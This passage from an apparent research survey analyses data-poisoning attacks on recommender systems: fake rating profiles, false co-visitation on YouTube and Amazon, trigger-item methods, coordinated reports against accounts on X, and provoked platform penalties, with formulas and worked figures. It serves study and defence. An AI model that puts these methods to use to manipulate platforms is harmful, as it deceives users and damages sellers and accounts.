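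The test counted people as horror fans if they had given 4 or 5 to at least three of five films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. On the item-based system, the average and bandwagon attacks had put the target film on fewer than 3% of lists, even when the lists were 50 films long. The segment attack had a modest effect on users in general and a much larger one on horror fans. Williams and colleagues reported a shift of 0.6 stars among horror fans with about ten fake profiles. A group defined by Harrison Ford films gave similar results. When Mobasher and colleagues loosened the definition of a horror fan, the effect weakened but remained strong even among people who had liked only two of the films.

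The item-based system was still harder to manipulate than the user-based one, and Williams and colleagues found a third kind that was more resistant than either. It groups users by taste and predicts from the whole group's profile instead of from individual neighbours, so no single fake user can become anyone's nearest match. The horror attack still affected it, but the effect stopped growing once fake users exceeded about 5% of real ones, whereas on the item-based system it kept growing.

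### Small datasets and large ones

A prediction shift of 0.6 stars on a dataset of 943 people is weak evidence of what would happen in a shop with millions of customers. In *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Aiolli, Conti and colleagues tested whether the classic attacks work when the attacker has only what a visitor to the site can collect. They simulated an attacker who had viewed 0.5% of the user and item pages, built fake profiles from that information, and added them to a nearest-neighbour system. The number of fake users was 5% of the number of real ones.

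On FilmTrust, a small site where people had rated a relatively large share of the films, the attacks generally put the target in people's top ten. On BookCrossing, which has about as many users but nine times as many items and far sparser ratings, none worked. On the larger datasets, including the Netflix data with 480,000 users, every attack built from collected data failed. The attacks typically raised the target's predicted rating by about one point, which usually wasn't enough to reach the top ten. Aiolli and colleagues concluded that such attacks can succeed on small, dense systems, but that most real systems are large and sparse.

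This result applies to attack types from 2004 and 2005 against a recommender that uses star ratings. Systems that learn from clicks and views may be easier to attack.

### False visits to live services

Many sites show a list of other items beside the one a visitor is looking at, under a heading such as "People who viewed this also viewed". The site counts how often people look at two items in the same session, and the items with the strongest connection go on the list. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when an attacker adds false visits to those counts. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people visited items $i$ and $j$ together, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are their total visits, the score is

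$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i, w_j)}$$

YouTube's published method used $f = w_i w_j$, and Amazon's amounted to $\sqrt{w_i w_j}$. Both correct for popularity, because people often watch a famous video before or after almost any other, but the correction also makes little-known items easy to push. Suppose a video has 5,000 views, and the last video on its list has 40,000 views, 400 of them shared with the first. By YouTube's formula, a new video with 100 views needs only two false joint visits to take the last place. YouTube limited this effect by leaving out videos below a minimum number of views. If the minimum were 500, the new video would need 400 more visits before it could appear on any list, so in this example the number of false visits needed depends mostly on the minimum rather than on the competing video.

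The attacker then has to choose which items' lists to aim for. A popular item's list reaches more people but usually takes more false visits to get into. Yang and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker has a fixed number of false visits and tries to maximise the chance that a random visitor sees the target. They considered three levels of knowledge. The best informed attacker has the site's internal counts. The next sees the lists and each item's number of views, as on YouTube. The least informed sees only the lists and has to guess popularity from public clues, such as the number of reviews. In a simulation with 100,000 items, the least informed attacker still achieved almost a third of what the best informed one did. Replacing exact view counts with ranges 2,000 views wide cut the effect of the attack by about 40%.

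Yang and colleagues then attacked YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. For each site, they chose 20 items to promote, spent about a week estimating what the site didn't reveal, and ran the attack for three weeks from a single computer. On YouTube, they added about 2,400 false joint visits every 12 hours and aimed for videos with 500 to 10,000 views. More than half of their attempts succeeded. By the end, the average target appeared beside more than 200 other videos, which together had more than 600,000 views.

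The attack was less effective on the other sites, which didn't show how many views an item had. On eBay a smaller share of attempts worked, and the site gave much more weight to visits from registered users. On Yelp the average target reached the lists of more than 20 other restaurants, although some positions on the lists never changed, perhaps because businesses had paid for them. On LinkedIn the average target appeared on the pages of about 15 more people. Once a product had sold about five times, Amazon replaced its list of viewed items with one based on purchases, and faking purchases was too expensive to try.

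This evidence is still unusually direct because the attacks changed lists that real customers could see. Every other experiment in this section, including those from 2025 and 2026, used stored datasets and recommenders that the researchers had trained themselves. But the 600,000 figure counts earlier views of the neighbouring videos, not people who saw the target, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone clicked on a target or bought it. The results also apply to the services as they worked in 2017 or earlier.

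### Attacks fitted to the algorithm

The classic attacks are rules of thumb and, as *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) pointed out, are not optimised for any particular type of recommender. In optimised attacks, the attacker works out the most damaging data for one kind of system. Early examples were Li and colleagues' gradient method for matrix factorisation in 2016 and the false-visit attack in 2017. The 2018 paper did this for recommenders that treat users and items as a network. Tang and colleagues improved the calculations in 2020, and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021) applied the approach to recommenders that use neural networks.

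Fitting an attack to one algorithm is difficult because an attacker rarely knows which algorithm a site uses. The standard solution is to train a substitute model on similar data, optimise the fake profiles against it, and hope that they also work on the real system. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* aims to make this more likely. The number of fake accounts required is another difficulty. According to *IndirectAD*, attacks typically needed fake users equal to at least 1% of the real ones to make a noticeable difference, which means 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users.

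### Promoting an item through another item

*IndirectAD* tries to reduce that number with an intermediate item, called a trigger. An item unrelated to a group's tastes is hard to push to them directly, so the attacker finds another item that is easy to push to that group, promotes it, and puts it in the same fake profiles as the target. The recommender learns that the two go together and starts to recommend the target to people who like the trigger. To find a trigger, the attacker runs one step of an optimised attack on the substitute model for each candidate and keeps the item that responds most. Half of each later optimisation step goes to promoting the trigger and half to promoting the target.

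The attacker doesn't know the site's algorithm but does have some of its data, or data from a closely related site. In the experiments the attacker's copy covered half of the users. The audience was one of ten groups of users with similar histories, and the measure was the share of that group with the target in their top 20. These are the results for WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation designed for clicks and purchases, with Tang and colleagues' attack for comparison:

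| Dataset | Fake users | No attack | Tang and colleagues | *IndirectAD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 (0.1%) | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon books | 5 (0.05%) | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Amazon art supplies | 9 (0.1%) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Amazon art supplies | 4 (0.05%) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Steam games | 15 (0.1%) | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| Steam games | 7 (0.05%) | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
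| MovieLens | 3 (0.1%) | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |
| MovieLens | 1 (0.05%) | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

The effect is real but small. All the figures for the books group are multiples of 1 in 1,050, which would fit a group of 1,050 people, 12 of whom saw the target after an attack with ten fake users. More than one extra reader per fake account may be worthwhile for an attacker, but about 99% of such a group would still not have seen the target. The MovieLens figures for a single fake user are even weaker, because the attack added 0.38 points, less than the 0.46-point difference between the two unattacked systems, which should be alike.

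The indirect method's advantage over direct promotion also varies between experiments. When the audience was a random third of the book users instead of a like-minded group, Tang and colleagues' method had no success in one test. In another test, apparently with the same settings, its success rate was 0.31% with ten fake users and 0.15% with five, compared with 0.74% and 0.19% for the indirect method. The gap at five fake users is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The trigger therefore seems to help at a share of 0.1% (ten fake users), but the evidence at 0.05% (five) is mixed.

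*IndirectAD* warns against applying its results to large commercial platforms, where an attacker would also face the cost of opening accounts and checks for fraud, and notes that data from an unrelated site might be a poor substitute. However, profiles built against WRMF also worked on two neural-network recommenders, so an attacker might not need to know the algorithm. With ten fake users, 0.76% of the books group saw the target on each of these recommenders.

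### Pushing an item in a generative recommender

Zhang and colleagues use "trigger" differently in AlignPoison, their attack on recommenders that generate the code of the next item. Their trigger is a popular item that a real person has just looked at, and the attacker wants the target to be recommended next. For example, a seller of metal clamps might want them to appear whenever someone has just looked at a best-selling caliper.

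Each false history consists of a few ordinary items, then the trigger, then the target. The order matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues first tried false histories in which random items came directly before the target, and these had almost no effect. Adding the trigger just before the target made the attack work, because the model learns which items follow which.

They then improved the items in front of the trigger. The attacker sends short histories to the recommender and looks for those after which it already ranks the trigger highly. Among these, the attacker prefers histories made up of items that the recommender often suggests, since real people are more likely to have them in their own histories. The table gives the increase in the target's top-ten hit ratio among people who had just looked at the trigger, in percentage points:

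| Dataset | False histories | Random items, no trigger | Random items, then trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial supplies | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Amazon industrial supplies | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Amazon office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Amazon office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| Short videos | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

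The trigger accounts for most of the effect on the Amazon data. Choosing the earlier items carefully helps most when the attacker can add only a little data. It makes almost no difference for office products at 1%.

Zhang and colleagues publish only these increases, not the hit ratios before and after. Their targets came from the least popular fifth of the catalogue, so the model probably rarely recommended them before the attack. In one example, a person had looked at cutting oil, an angle gauge and a caliper. A metal clamp was not in that person's top 50 recommendations before the attack, and it ranked first after it. Ordinary recommendations stayed about as accurate as before, with a slight drop for short videos.

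The attacker can see the whole catalogue and query the recommender with any history, but can't see the model, real users' histories or how items are turned into codes. The attacker also can't edit item descriptions, which other attacks rely on. On the short-video data, limiting the attacker to 100 queries gave almost the same result as the full search. This method would be harder on a site that doesn't let outsiders submit histories of their choice, although an attacker could still use the cruder version with random items, which needs no queries.

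These increases can't be compared directly with those for *IndirectAD*, because they are measured only among people who have just looked at the trigger. If one history in a hundred ends with the caliper, an attack that gains 36.7 points shows the clamp to about another 0.37% of all users. The attack also needs five to twenty times the share of false data that *IndirectAD* needs, although its share is of histories and *IndirectAD*'s is of users. The training sets here had fewer than 40,000 interactions each. On a large video platform, half a percent of the data would be an enormous number of false histories, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether a much smaller share would be enough there.

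## Suppressing an item: bad ratings, displacement and provoked penalties

An attacker who wants an item recommended less often can give it bad ratings, lift other items above it, or make its owner look like a cheat so that the platform punishes them. The choice depends mostly on what feedback the site collects. A film site accepts one-star ratings and a social network accepts blocks and reports, but a shop that bases its recommendations only on purchases has no way to record dislike.

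### Bad ratings

The simplest nuke is the average attack with the target film rated 1 instead of 5. Researchers have also designed attacks specifically for nuking. In the love/hate attack, each fake user gives the target the lowest rating and a set of other films the highest, which requires no knowledge of the films or their ratings. In the reverse bandwagon attack, the fake users give the lowest rating to the target and to a few films that most people dislike, and rate some other films around the overall average. The attacker only has to know which films are widely disliked, and Zhang (2009), in *Reverse Bandwagon Profile Inject Attack against Recommender Systems*, noted that researchers consider this a low-knowledge attack.

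The love/hate attack benefits from a correction that many user-based systems make. Some people rate everything highly, so these systems don't average the neighbours' ratings directly. They measure how far each neighbour's rating of the film is from that neighbour's own average:

$$p_{ai} = \bar{r}_a + \frac{\sum_v s_{av}\,(r_{vi} - \bar{r}_v)}{\sum_v |s_{av}|}$$

Here $p_{ai}$ is viewer $a$'s predicted rating of film $i$, $\bar{r}_a$ is the viewer's average rating, and $s_{av}$ is the viewer's similarity to neighbour $v$. A fake user who gives 5 to every film except the target has a very high average, so that user's rating of 1 for the target counts as an extreme judgment. The table compares fake profiles of 20 films each. The last column is for a viewer with an average of 3.6 and three equally similar neighbours, one fake and two genuine, where the genuine ones rated the target 0.9 above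 their own averages. If all three were genuine and rated the film 0.9 above their own averages, the prediction would be 4.5.

| Attack | Ratings for the other 19 films | Fake user's average | Target's distance below it | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | About 3.6 each | 3.47 | 2.47 | 3.38 |
| Love/hate | 5 each | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.93 |
| Reverse bandwagon | 1 for three disliked films, about 3.6 for the rest | 3.08 | 2.08 | 3.51 |

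A fake user still has to become the viewer's neighbour. Suppose the system measures similarity by how far each rating is from that person's overall average. The love/hate user rates every film it rates except the target 0.2 above its average, so it matches viewers who also rated those films above their own averages. If a viewer with an average of 3.6 gave four of them 5, 4, 4 and 4, the similarity is 0.83. If the viewer gave them 5, 2, 4 and 3, the similarity is −0.09 and the fake user has no influence. Some systems instead calculate each person's average from only the films both people rated, as Burke and colleagues did in their example with Alice. The fake user's ratings of those films are all equal, so the correlation is undefined and the attack fails unless the attacker varies the ratings.

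Item-based systems are harder to nuke this way because they predict from the viewer's own ratings of similar films. A love/hate profile makes the target less similar to each of the highly rated films, as measured by the adjusted cosine described earlier. The target is 3.8 below the fake user's average and each other film is 0.2 above it, so the product of these deviations is −0.76. But lower similarity to some films doesn't necessarily lower the prediction. If the films that drop out of the calculation are ones the viewer disliked, the prediction goes up. This may be why Lam and Riedl's nuke with random ratings more than quadrupled the target films' appearances on an item-based system.

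The reverse bandwagon attack avoids this problem because it makes the target similar to films people dislike. The fake user rates the target and the three disliked films 2.08 below their average, so pairing the target with a disliked film adds about 4.3 to the sum, while pairing it with an ordinary film subtracts about 1.1. As an example with invented similarities, suppose a viewer's predicted rating of the target is based on two films, each with similarity 0.5, which the viewer rated 5 and 4. The prediction is 4.5. If the attack adds a disliked film with similarity 0.8 that the viewer rated 1, the prediction falls to 2.9. The attack's main limitation is that it can't affect a viewer who has never rated any of the disliked films.

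### Lowering an item for one group

Matrix factorisation doesn't use neighbourhoods that a fake user could join, so the attacker has to change the target item's hidden factors. *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* explains when this is easy. Pushes and nukes followed similar trends in that study, so its promotion experiments are also relevant to nukes, with the signs reversed.

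When new ratings arrive, the system recalculates an item's factors from the people who have rated it, genuine and fake. People who haven't rated it make no difference. In the simplest case, there is one hidden factor, everyone in the group has the value 1 for it, and the system applies no penalty for large values. The item's predicted rating is then just the average of its ratings. If the group's genuine members rate a film 4 and 100 fake users rate it 1, the prediction depends on how many genuine members rated it:

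| Genuine ratings | Fake ratings | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 250 | 100 | 3.14 |

The study tested a more realistic version with ten hidden factors. It used MovieLens and Goodreads data to generate 1,000 users in four groups of 250 with different tastes, and added 100 fake users who imitated one of the groups. For MovieLens, the published changes in the item's factors work out to a rise of about 2.2 stars in the target group when five of its members had rated the film, and about 0.55 stars when 250 had.

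Ratings from other groups gave much less protection. When nobody in the target group had rated the film, the rise was about 2.7 stars with five genuine ratings from each of the other groups, and still about 2.5 with 250 from each, or 750 in all. Enlarging the target group from 250 people to 1,000 without adding ratings of the film also made almost no difference.

This weakness is less useful to a nuke attacker than to a push attacker. The most exposed items are those that hardly anyone in the group has rated, and the system may not be recommending them to the group already. An exception is an item that is popular elsewhere and has just begun to reach a new group. The system recommends it to that group because of other people's ratings, but those ratings don't protect it there.

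An attack on one group can also affect the others, because all groups share the item's factors. In the MovieLens and Goodreads data, the groups' tastes overlapped, and the other groups' predictions generally moved in the same direction as the target group's. In principle, though, lowering a film for one group could raise it for a group with opposite tastes. In a test with two fake users for every genuine member of the target group, the predicted ratings of similar items also moved with the target item's, and the closer the resemblance, the more they moved. A seller who nukes a close competitor could therefore hurt their own product, although the effect on similar items was small compared with the effect on the target.

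These attacks also used fake users equal to 10% of the genuine ones, many more than *IndirectAD* used. The study doesn't show how much a nuke attack could achieve with 0.1%.

### Blocks, mutes and reports

Social networks deliberately collect negative feedback. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of its recommendation code, including how it treated this feedback. On 3 April 2023 MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of software flaws known as CVE, added an entry about this code, *CVE-2023-29218* (2023). According to the copy in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, attackers could lower an account's reputation score by getting many accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report it together, and people did this in March and April 2023.

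NVD's analysts judged that anyone could exploit the flaw over the internet, without special access or any mistake by the victim. They rated its effect on availability as high and found no effect on confidentiality or integrity. But a campaign against one account is a nuke attack, so Li and colleagues would have called it an integrity attack.

The company disputed the entry, arguing that letting people unfollow, mute, block and report accounts, and letting those actions affect ranking, was "a conscious design decision" and not a vulnerability. MITRE marked the entry as disputed in June 2023 and added the company's reply.

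The company is right that a network that ignored blocks and reports would keep recommending spammers to people who had asked not to see them, but its reply doesn't address coordination. A thousand blocks are a genuine signal if 1,000 people each decide to block an account, but they are an attack, by the definition researchers use, if one person controls all 1,000 accounts. The CVE entry covers both cases and a third in which real people block an account because someone asked them to. Twitter's ranking code received the same signals in all three.

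The published code supports the claim that coordinated signals could lower an account's score, but the evidence of harm is thin. Neither entry gives figures for how much reach any account lost. A February 2025 assessment in OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-29218* lists exploitation as "none", which conflicts with the statement that people had already exploited the flaw.

In 2023, Twitter's ranking formula also gave a high weight to the predicted probability that a viewer would reject a post, for instance by choosing "not interested in this tweet". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this because it let people improve their feeds by showing the system what they didn't want.

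X published new code early in 2026 but left out the weights "for security reasons", Engadget reported in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. X released working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The table's August figures come from Social Media Today, which relied on Business Insider's reading of the code. The early December figures come from *X AI Algorithm Update*, a thread by Mick, an X user who follows each release with the help of an AI model. The columns headed "in likes" show each weight divided by the weight of a like.

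| Predicted action | August 2026 | In likes | December 2026 | In likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.708 | 1 |
| Report | −234 | −468 | −234 | −331 |
| Mute | −59 | −118 | −58.8 | −83 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | −86 | −55.72 | −79 |
| Block | −31 | −62 | −31.2 | −44 |

X raised the penalty for "not interested" several times during the autumn. It also raised the weight of a like, so every negative action in the table counted for less relative to a like in December than in August.

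X applies these weights to predicted probabilities, not to counts of likes and reports, so one report doesn't cancel hundreds of likes. For each post and viewer, X's model estimates the probability of about 60 actions, and X multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer also used AI to go through the August code, explains that reports need a large weight because they are so rare. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 40% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of tapping "not interested". With the December weights, the like adds about 0.28 and "not interested" subtracts about 0.56, so the total is about −0.27, ignoring other actions. X maps negative totals to a narrow band just above zero, which puts the post below every post with a positive total. If the chance of "not interested" were 0.3%, the total would be about +0.12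 and the post would compete normally.

An attacker therefore can't subtract points from a post by reporting it. Social Media Today concluded that the penalties apply only to the viewer concerned and don't reduce a post's wider reach. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* concludes more cautiously that coordinated reports could still affect the model's training data or the moderation systems outside the formula. X's model learns from what users do, so if fake accounts that resemble a writer's likely readers keep reporting that writer, the model could start predicting reports from similar genuine readers. That would be poisoning in the usual sense, and the published weights would then magnify a small change in the prediction. With the December weights, raising the predicted probability of a report from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 lowers a post's score as much as removing a 30% chance of a like.

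X also has a separate set of rules that determines whether a viewer may see a post. These rules are stricter for posts by people the viewer doesn't follow, so a post can be hidden from strangers while followers still see it. A campaign of false reports would probably do the most harm by influencing these decisions, but the code doesn't show how much reports contribute to them.

### Lifting other items above the target

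On a system that records only clicks, views and purchases, the main way to lower an item's rank is to raise others. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* therefore concentrates on push attacks. It argues that an attacker can nuke an item by making other items more popular until the target drops off the list, which is "in a sense" equivalent to a push.

For a single user, the argument holds. If the target is in place $r$ on a list of $K$ items and $m$ items from below overtake it, its new place is $r + m$. It leaves the list when $r + m$ is greater than $K$, so the attacker needs

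$$m = K - r + 1$$

An attacker can push a target off a top-ten list by promoting other items above it. This takes one item if the target is tenth, three if it is eighth and ten if it is first. Promoted items that enter the list below the target don't move it. If the target is eighth and the attacker lifts a new item to ninth place, the item that was tenth drops off and the target stays eighth.

The argument is much weaker across many users, because the target has a different place on each list. Suppose it appears on 1,000 top-ten lists, 100 times in each place, and the attacker lifts the same few items from outside the lists to a position above it on every one:

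| Method | Lists the target leaves | Other items knocked off lists |
|---|---|---|
| Lift 1 item | 100 | 900 |
| Lift 3 items | 300 | 2,700 |
| Lift 10 items | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Lower the target directly | 1,000 | 0 |

When promoted items displace the target, other items lose nine places across users' lists for every list the target leaves. Direct demotion changes only one item per list, and the next item fills the gap. *PORE* measures the overlap between lists before and after an attack. By that measure, lifting three items leaves seven of each user's ten recommendations unchanged, while lowering the target leaves nine.

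The table also assumes that every push works on every user, but in experiments pushes have worked on far fewer. If each of three pushed items lands above the target on 20% of lists, and these successes are independent, all three do so on only 0.8% of lists. An attacker who pushes ten items would get at least three of them above the target on about 32% of lists. That would remove a target in eighth place from about a third of lists, but would almost never remove one in first place. Real pushes are unlikely to be independent, since a user whose recommendations are easy to change for one item may be easy to change for another. In the best case for the attacker, all three pushes succeed on the same 20% of lists and remove an eighth-placed target from all of them.

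Each fake user can rate more than one target item, so promoting ten items needn't take ten times as many accounts as promoting one, though the items must share each fake user's limited number of ratings. Displacement takes the least effort for an attacker who already plans to push an item, because the same push also moves any rival in last place off the list.

On a system without negative feedback, an attacker may also be able to suppress an item without displacing it, because corrections for popularity can make extra views a disadvantage. Suppose a video with 40,000 views received another 40,000 from people who watched nothing else. Its score on another video's list of related videos would halve under YouTube's published formula and fall by 29% under Amazon's. These figures follow from the formulas alone. On a real site, the extra views might also make the video more prominent elsewhere,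 and 40,000 is a lot of false views to lower it in one kind of list.

Even a successful displacement doesn't change the target's star rating, reviews or place in search results, so someone who looks for the item still finds it with its reputation intact. Displacement and bad ratings are equivalent only to an attacker who cares solely about whether the item appears on a recommendation list.

### Provoking a penalty

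Platforms punish sellers who fake their own popularity, and an attacker can try to get another seller punished for it. On a shopping site, for example, an attacker could place fake orders with a rival's shop so that the platform demotes it. The attacker could also post fake positive reviews of a rival's product so that the seller appears to have paid for them.

What goes in is the same as in a push attack. The platform receives false orders or false praise for the target item, and the attack works only if the platform notices them and blames the wrong person. If it doesn't notice, the attacker has promoted a competitor. Let $q$ be the probability that the platform catches the false data and punishes the seller, $L$ the seller's loss from the penalty, and $G$ the seller's gain if the false data goes unnoticed. The attack hurts the seller on average if

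$$qL > (1 - q)\,G$$

If a penalty would cost the shop 10,000 in sales and unnoticed orders would bring it an extra 2,000, the attack hurts the shop on average when $q$ is greater than 1/6. The attacker also has to pay for the orders, and some of that money may end up with the rival. The inequality leaves out the case where the platform notices the false data, removes it and punishes nobody, so that the attacker gains nothing.

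Provoking a penalty makes a platform's defences part of the attack, since better detection raises $q$ unless the platform also gets better at identifying who was responsible. The experiments by Lam and Riedl, Li and colleagues and most others can't measure this, because they model a recommender without the rules that a platform enforces.

An outsider can provoke a penalty only if other people's behaviour can trigger it. Many of the penalties in X's code depend instead on what the author writes, such as the labels Mick lists for posts that fish for replies and for people who paste the same reply under many posts. But Mick also found a rule that X has built but not switched on. It would cut a post's score by 70% for people who don't follow its author if the post gets more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. X calls this "negativity", presumably because people often repost things to complain about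 them.

Anyone can repost a post. A post with 1,000 likes and 50 reposts would be under the limit, and 21 more reposts would put it over. If X switched the rule on and counted reposts from all accounts equally, a small number of fake accounts could suppress a post by reposting it, although a repost is normally a sign of approval. X may have safeguards that the public code doesn't include, and the rule may never go live.

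## Push and nuke attacks compared under the same conditions

A fair comparison of push and nuke attacks must use the same target items, system, and number of fake users for both, and change only the rating those users give the targets. Lam and Riedl ran such a comparison in 2004, and few experiments since have controlled the conditions as closely.

### Twenty-four attacks on MovieLens

Their data contained 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 people. They chose 22 target films that differed as much as possible, with between 0 and 2,654 ratings each. They ran 24 experiments, covering every combination of two systems (user-based and item-based), two attacks (random and average), two goals (push and nuke) and three numbers of fake users (25, 50 and 100).

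Each fake user rated every film in the catalogue. A hundred fake users equalled only 1.3% of the number of genuine users, but they added about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as the genuine users had given. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that an operator could easily spot accounts with so many ratings. The experiment therefore measures how the algorithms react to false data and shows little about what an attacker could do undetected.

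The table shows the results for 100 fake users. The shift is the average change in the targets' predicted ratings in the direction the attacker wanted, and the last column gives the average number of target films in a person's top 40.

| System | Attack | Shift in stars | Change in appearances | Target films in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | None | | | 0.57 |
| | Random push | 0.83 | +1,649% | 9.97 |
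| | Average push | 1.30 | +1,918% | 11.50 |
| | Random nuke | 0.76 | −32% | 0.39 |
| | Average nuke | 0.96 | −75% | 0.14 |
| Item-based | None | | | 0.24 |
| | Random push | 0.07 | +229% | 0.79 |
| | Average push | 0.47 | +117% | 0.52 |
| | Random nuke | −0.09 | +333% | 1.04 |
| | Average nuke | 0.36 | −71% | 0.07 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages, which Lam and Riedl label as changes. But in their text they describe the 1,918% as a "nineteen-fold" increase and write that the random nuke made the films appear "over three times as often", which would fit ratios better than changes. If the percentages are ratios, the two figures would be 10.9 and 0.80 films instead of 11.5 and 1.04.

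On the user-based system, the strongest push attack put more than half of the 22 target films on the average person's 40-film list, filling over a quarter of it. The strongest nuke attack removed an average of 0.43 films per list, so in absolute terms the push changed lists about 25 times as much.

The results were stranger for the item-based system, where the random nuke put the targets on more lists than any other attack. It raised their predicted ratings by less than a tenth of a star, but increased their appearances by 146% with 25 fake users and by 333% with 100. Lam and Riedl could not explain this. In small examples, they had seen that an attack on an item-based system can push an item for some users while nuking it for others, and they suggested that something similar might have happened here.

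The average push moved predictions almost seven times as far as the random push but produced a smaller increase in appearances, and that increase shrank from 158% with 25 fake users to 117% with 100. An attacker on this system would have had to choose among several similar attacks, and the predicted ratings would have been a poor guide.

### Little-rated films

Lam and Riedl also tested which films were easiest to attack. On the user-based system, the number of ratings a film had was closely related to how much a push increased its appearances ($r^2 = 0.874$), and films with few ratings gained the most. How much people disagreed about a film made no difference.

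Films with few ratings were easier to attack because the algorithm predicted a rating from the 20 most similar users who had rated the film. If only seven genuine people have rated it, at least 13 of those 20 places are open to fake users, provided they are similar enough to the viewer. A film with 2,654 ratings has plenty of genuine neighbours to fill those places. Enlarging the neighbourhood to 500 didn't help, and if anything made the system slightly easier to attack. Lam and Riedl noted that new films have few ratings and are also the ones sellers most want to push.

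They did not run this analysis for nukes on people's lists, because so few of the targets were there to begin with.

The finding may not carry over to systems that learn from clicks. *IndirectAD* divided Amazon books into four groups by number of clicks. For the less-clicked half of the catalogue, an ordinary push with fake users equal to 0.05% of the genuine ones had little or no effect. Lam and Riedl's largest attack used more than 25 times that share of fake users, each of whom rated every item, so the two results don't contradict each other. But having little genuine data evidently doesn't make an item easy to push when the attacker can add very little false data.

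### The stronger attack depends on the measure

The same pair of attacks can support opposite conclusions. These are the average push and the average nuke on the user-based system, with 100 fake users each:

| Measure | Push | Nuke | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in predicted rating | 1.30 | 0.96 | Push |
| Change in target films in the top 40 | +10.93 | −0.43 | Push |
| Share of the largest possible change | 51% | 75% | Nuke |
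| Increase in mean absolute error | 0.019 | 0.023 | Nuke |

The third row compares each change with the largest change the attack could have made. A push could have added 21.43 films to the average list, since there were 22 targets and 0.57 were already on it, while a nuke could only have removed the 0.57.

The last row contains the largest increase in error in all 24 experiments. In all 12 pairs, the nuke raised the error at least as much as the matching push. All the increases were small, partly because the 22 targets had only about 1% of the ratings. If every prediction for those films had become a full star worse, the overall error would have risen by about 0.01. The rest of the increase came either from larger errors on the few popular targets or from the random scores the fake users gave to other films.

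Lam and Riedl thought pushes might be easier on MovieLens because the average rating is above the midpoint of the scale, so predictions start closer to the top. This helps explain why many more predictions reached 5 than 1, but not why the nuke moved predictions slightly less than the push in the first row of the table. A fake user in the random attack has an average rating of about 3.6, so a false 1 is 2.6 stars below that average and a false 5 is only 1.4 above it. Since the system predicts from such differences, the nuke should have moved predictions further.

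The effect of the midpoint is easiest to see in a plain average, such as the one a shop displays beside a product. If a product has $n$ ratings with an average of $a$, and an attacker adds $k$ ratings of $r$ stars, the average changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{k\,(r - a)}{n + k}$$

Suppose 100 people have rated a product and their average is 4.2. Ten false 5s raise it to 4.27, and ten false 1s lower it to 3.91. The nuke moves the average four times as far because 4.2 is 3.2 stars from the bottom of the scale and only 0.8 from the top. After the nuke, 40 more 5-star ratings would be needed to bring the average back to 4.2. For a product averaging 3, the two attacks would be equally strong, and for one averaging 2, the push would move the average three times as far as the nuke.

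Recommendation lists can reverse this. If the product with the 4.2 average is recommended to only 2 people in 1,000, a nuke can remove it from at most 2 lists, while a push can add it to as many as 998. A best-seller on 900 lists can lose 900 places and gain only 100. So for the seller of a well-liked but obscure product, a nuke on the recommender can do little harm, but one on the star rating next to the "buy" button can do a lot.

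Researchers choose targets to suit the type of attack. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) tests only nukes, on the grounds that they are meant for popular items, and targets the best-rated film among those with at least 50 ratings. It sets the number of fake profiles at 10% to 20% of the number of ratings the target already has, whereas most push studies count fake users as a share of all users. These choices are sensible for each type of attack, but they mean that the results of push and nuke studies can't be compared directly.

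### Six algorithms, two directions

Moosleitner, Specht and Zangerle (2021), in *Co-rating Attacks on Recommendation Algorithms*, compared push and nuke attacks on more algorithms, using the same small MovieLens dataset as Williams and colleagues. One account rates two films, the target and a film that a particular viewer loves, and the system retrains. The account then repeats the two ratings, up to 100 times. In one version the attacker uses a new account, and in another the account of the site's most active user.

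The six algorithms were co-clustering (which groups users and films at the same time), Slope One (which predicts from the average difference between two films' ratings), two nearest-neighbour methods, and two kinds of matrix factorisation, SVD and NMF. A push succeeded if the target reached the top ten in the average ranking, and a nuke succeeded if the target fell at least ten places.

| Algorithm | Push, new account | Push, most active account | Nuke, new account | Nuke, most active account |
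|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, basic | Failed | Just short of the top ten | Large fall | Large fall |
| Nearest neighbour, with averages | Failed | Just short of the top ten | Slow fall, to about 110th | Large fall |
| Co-clustering | Succeeded | Succeeded | Large fall | Large fall |
| Slope One | No change | Stopped around 200th | Hardly any change | Large fall |
| SVD | Erratic, failed | Erratic, failed | Small changes | Small changes |
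| NMF | Erratic, failed | Erratic, failed | Large fall | Small changes |

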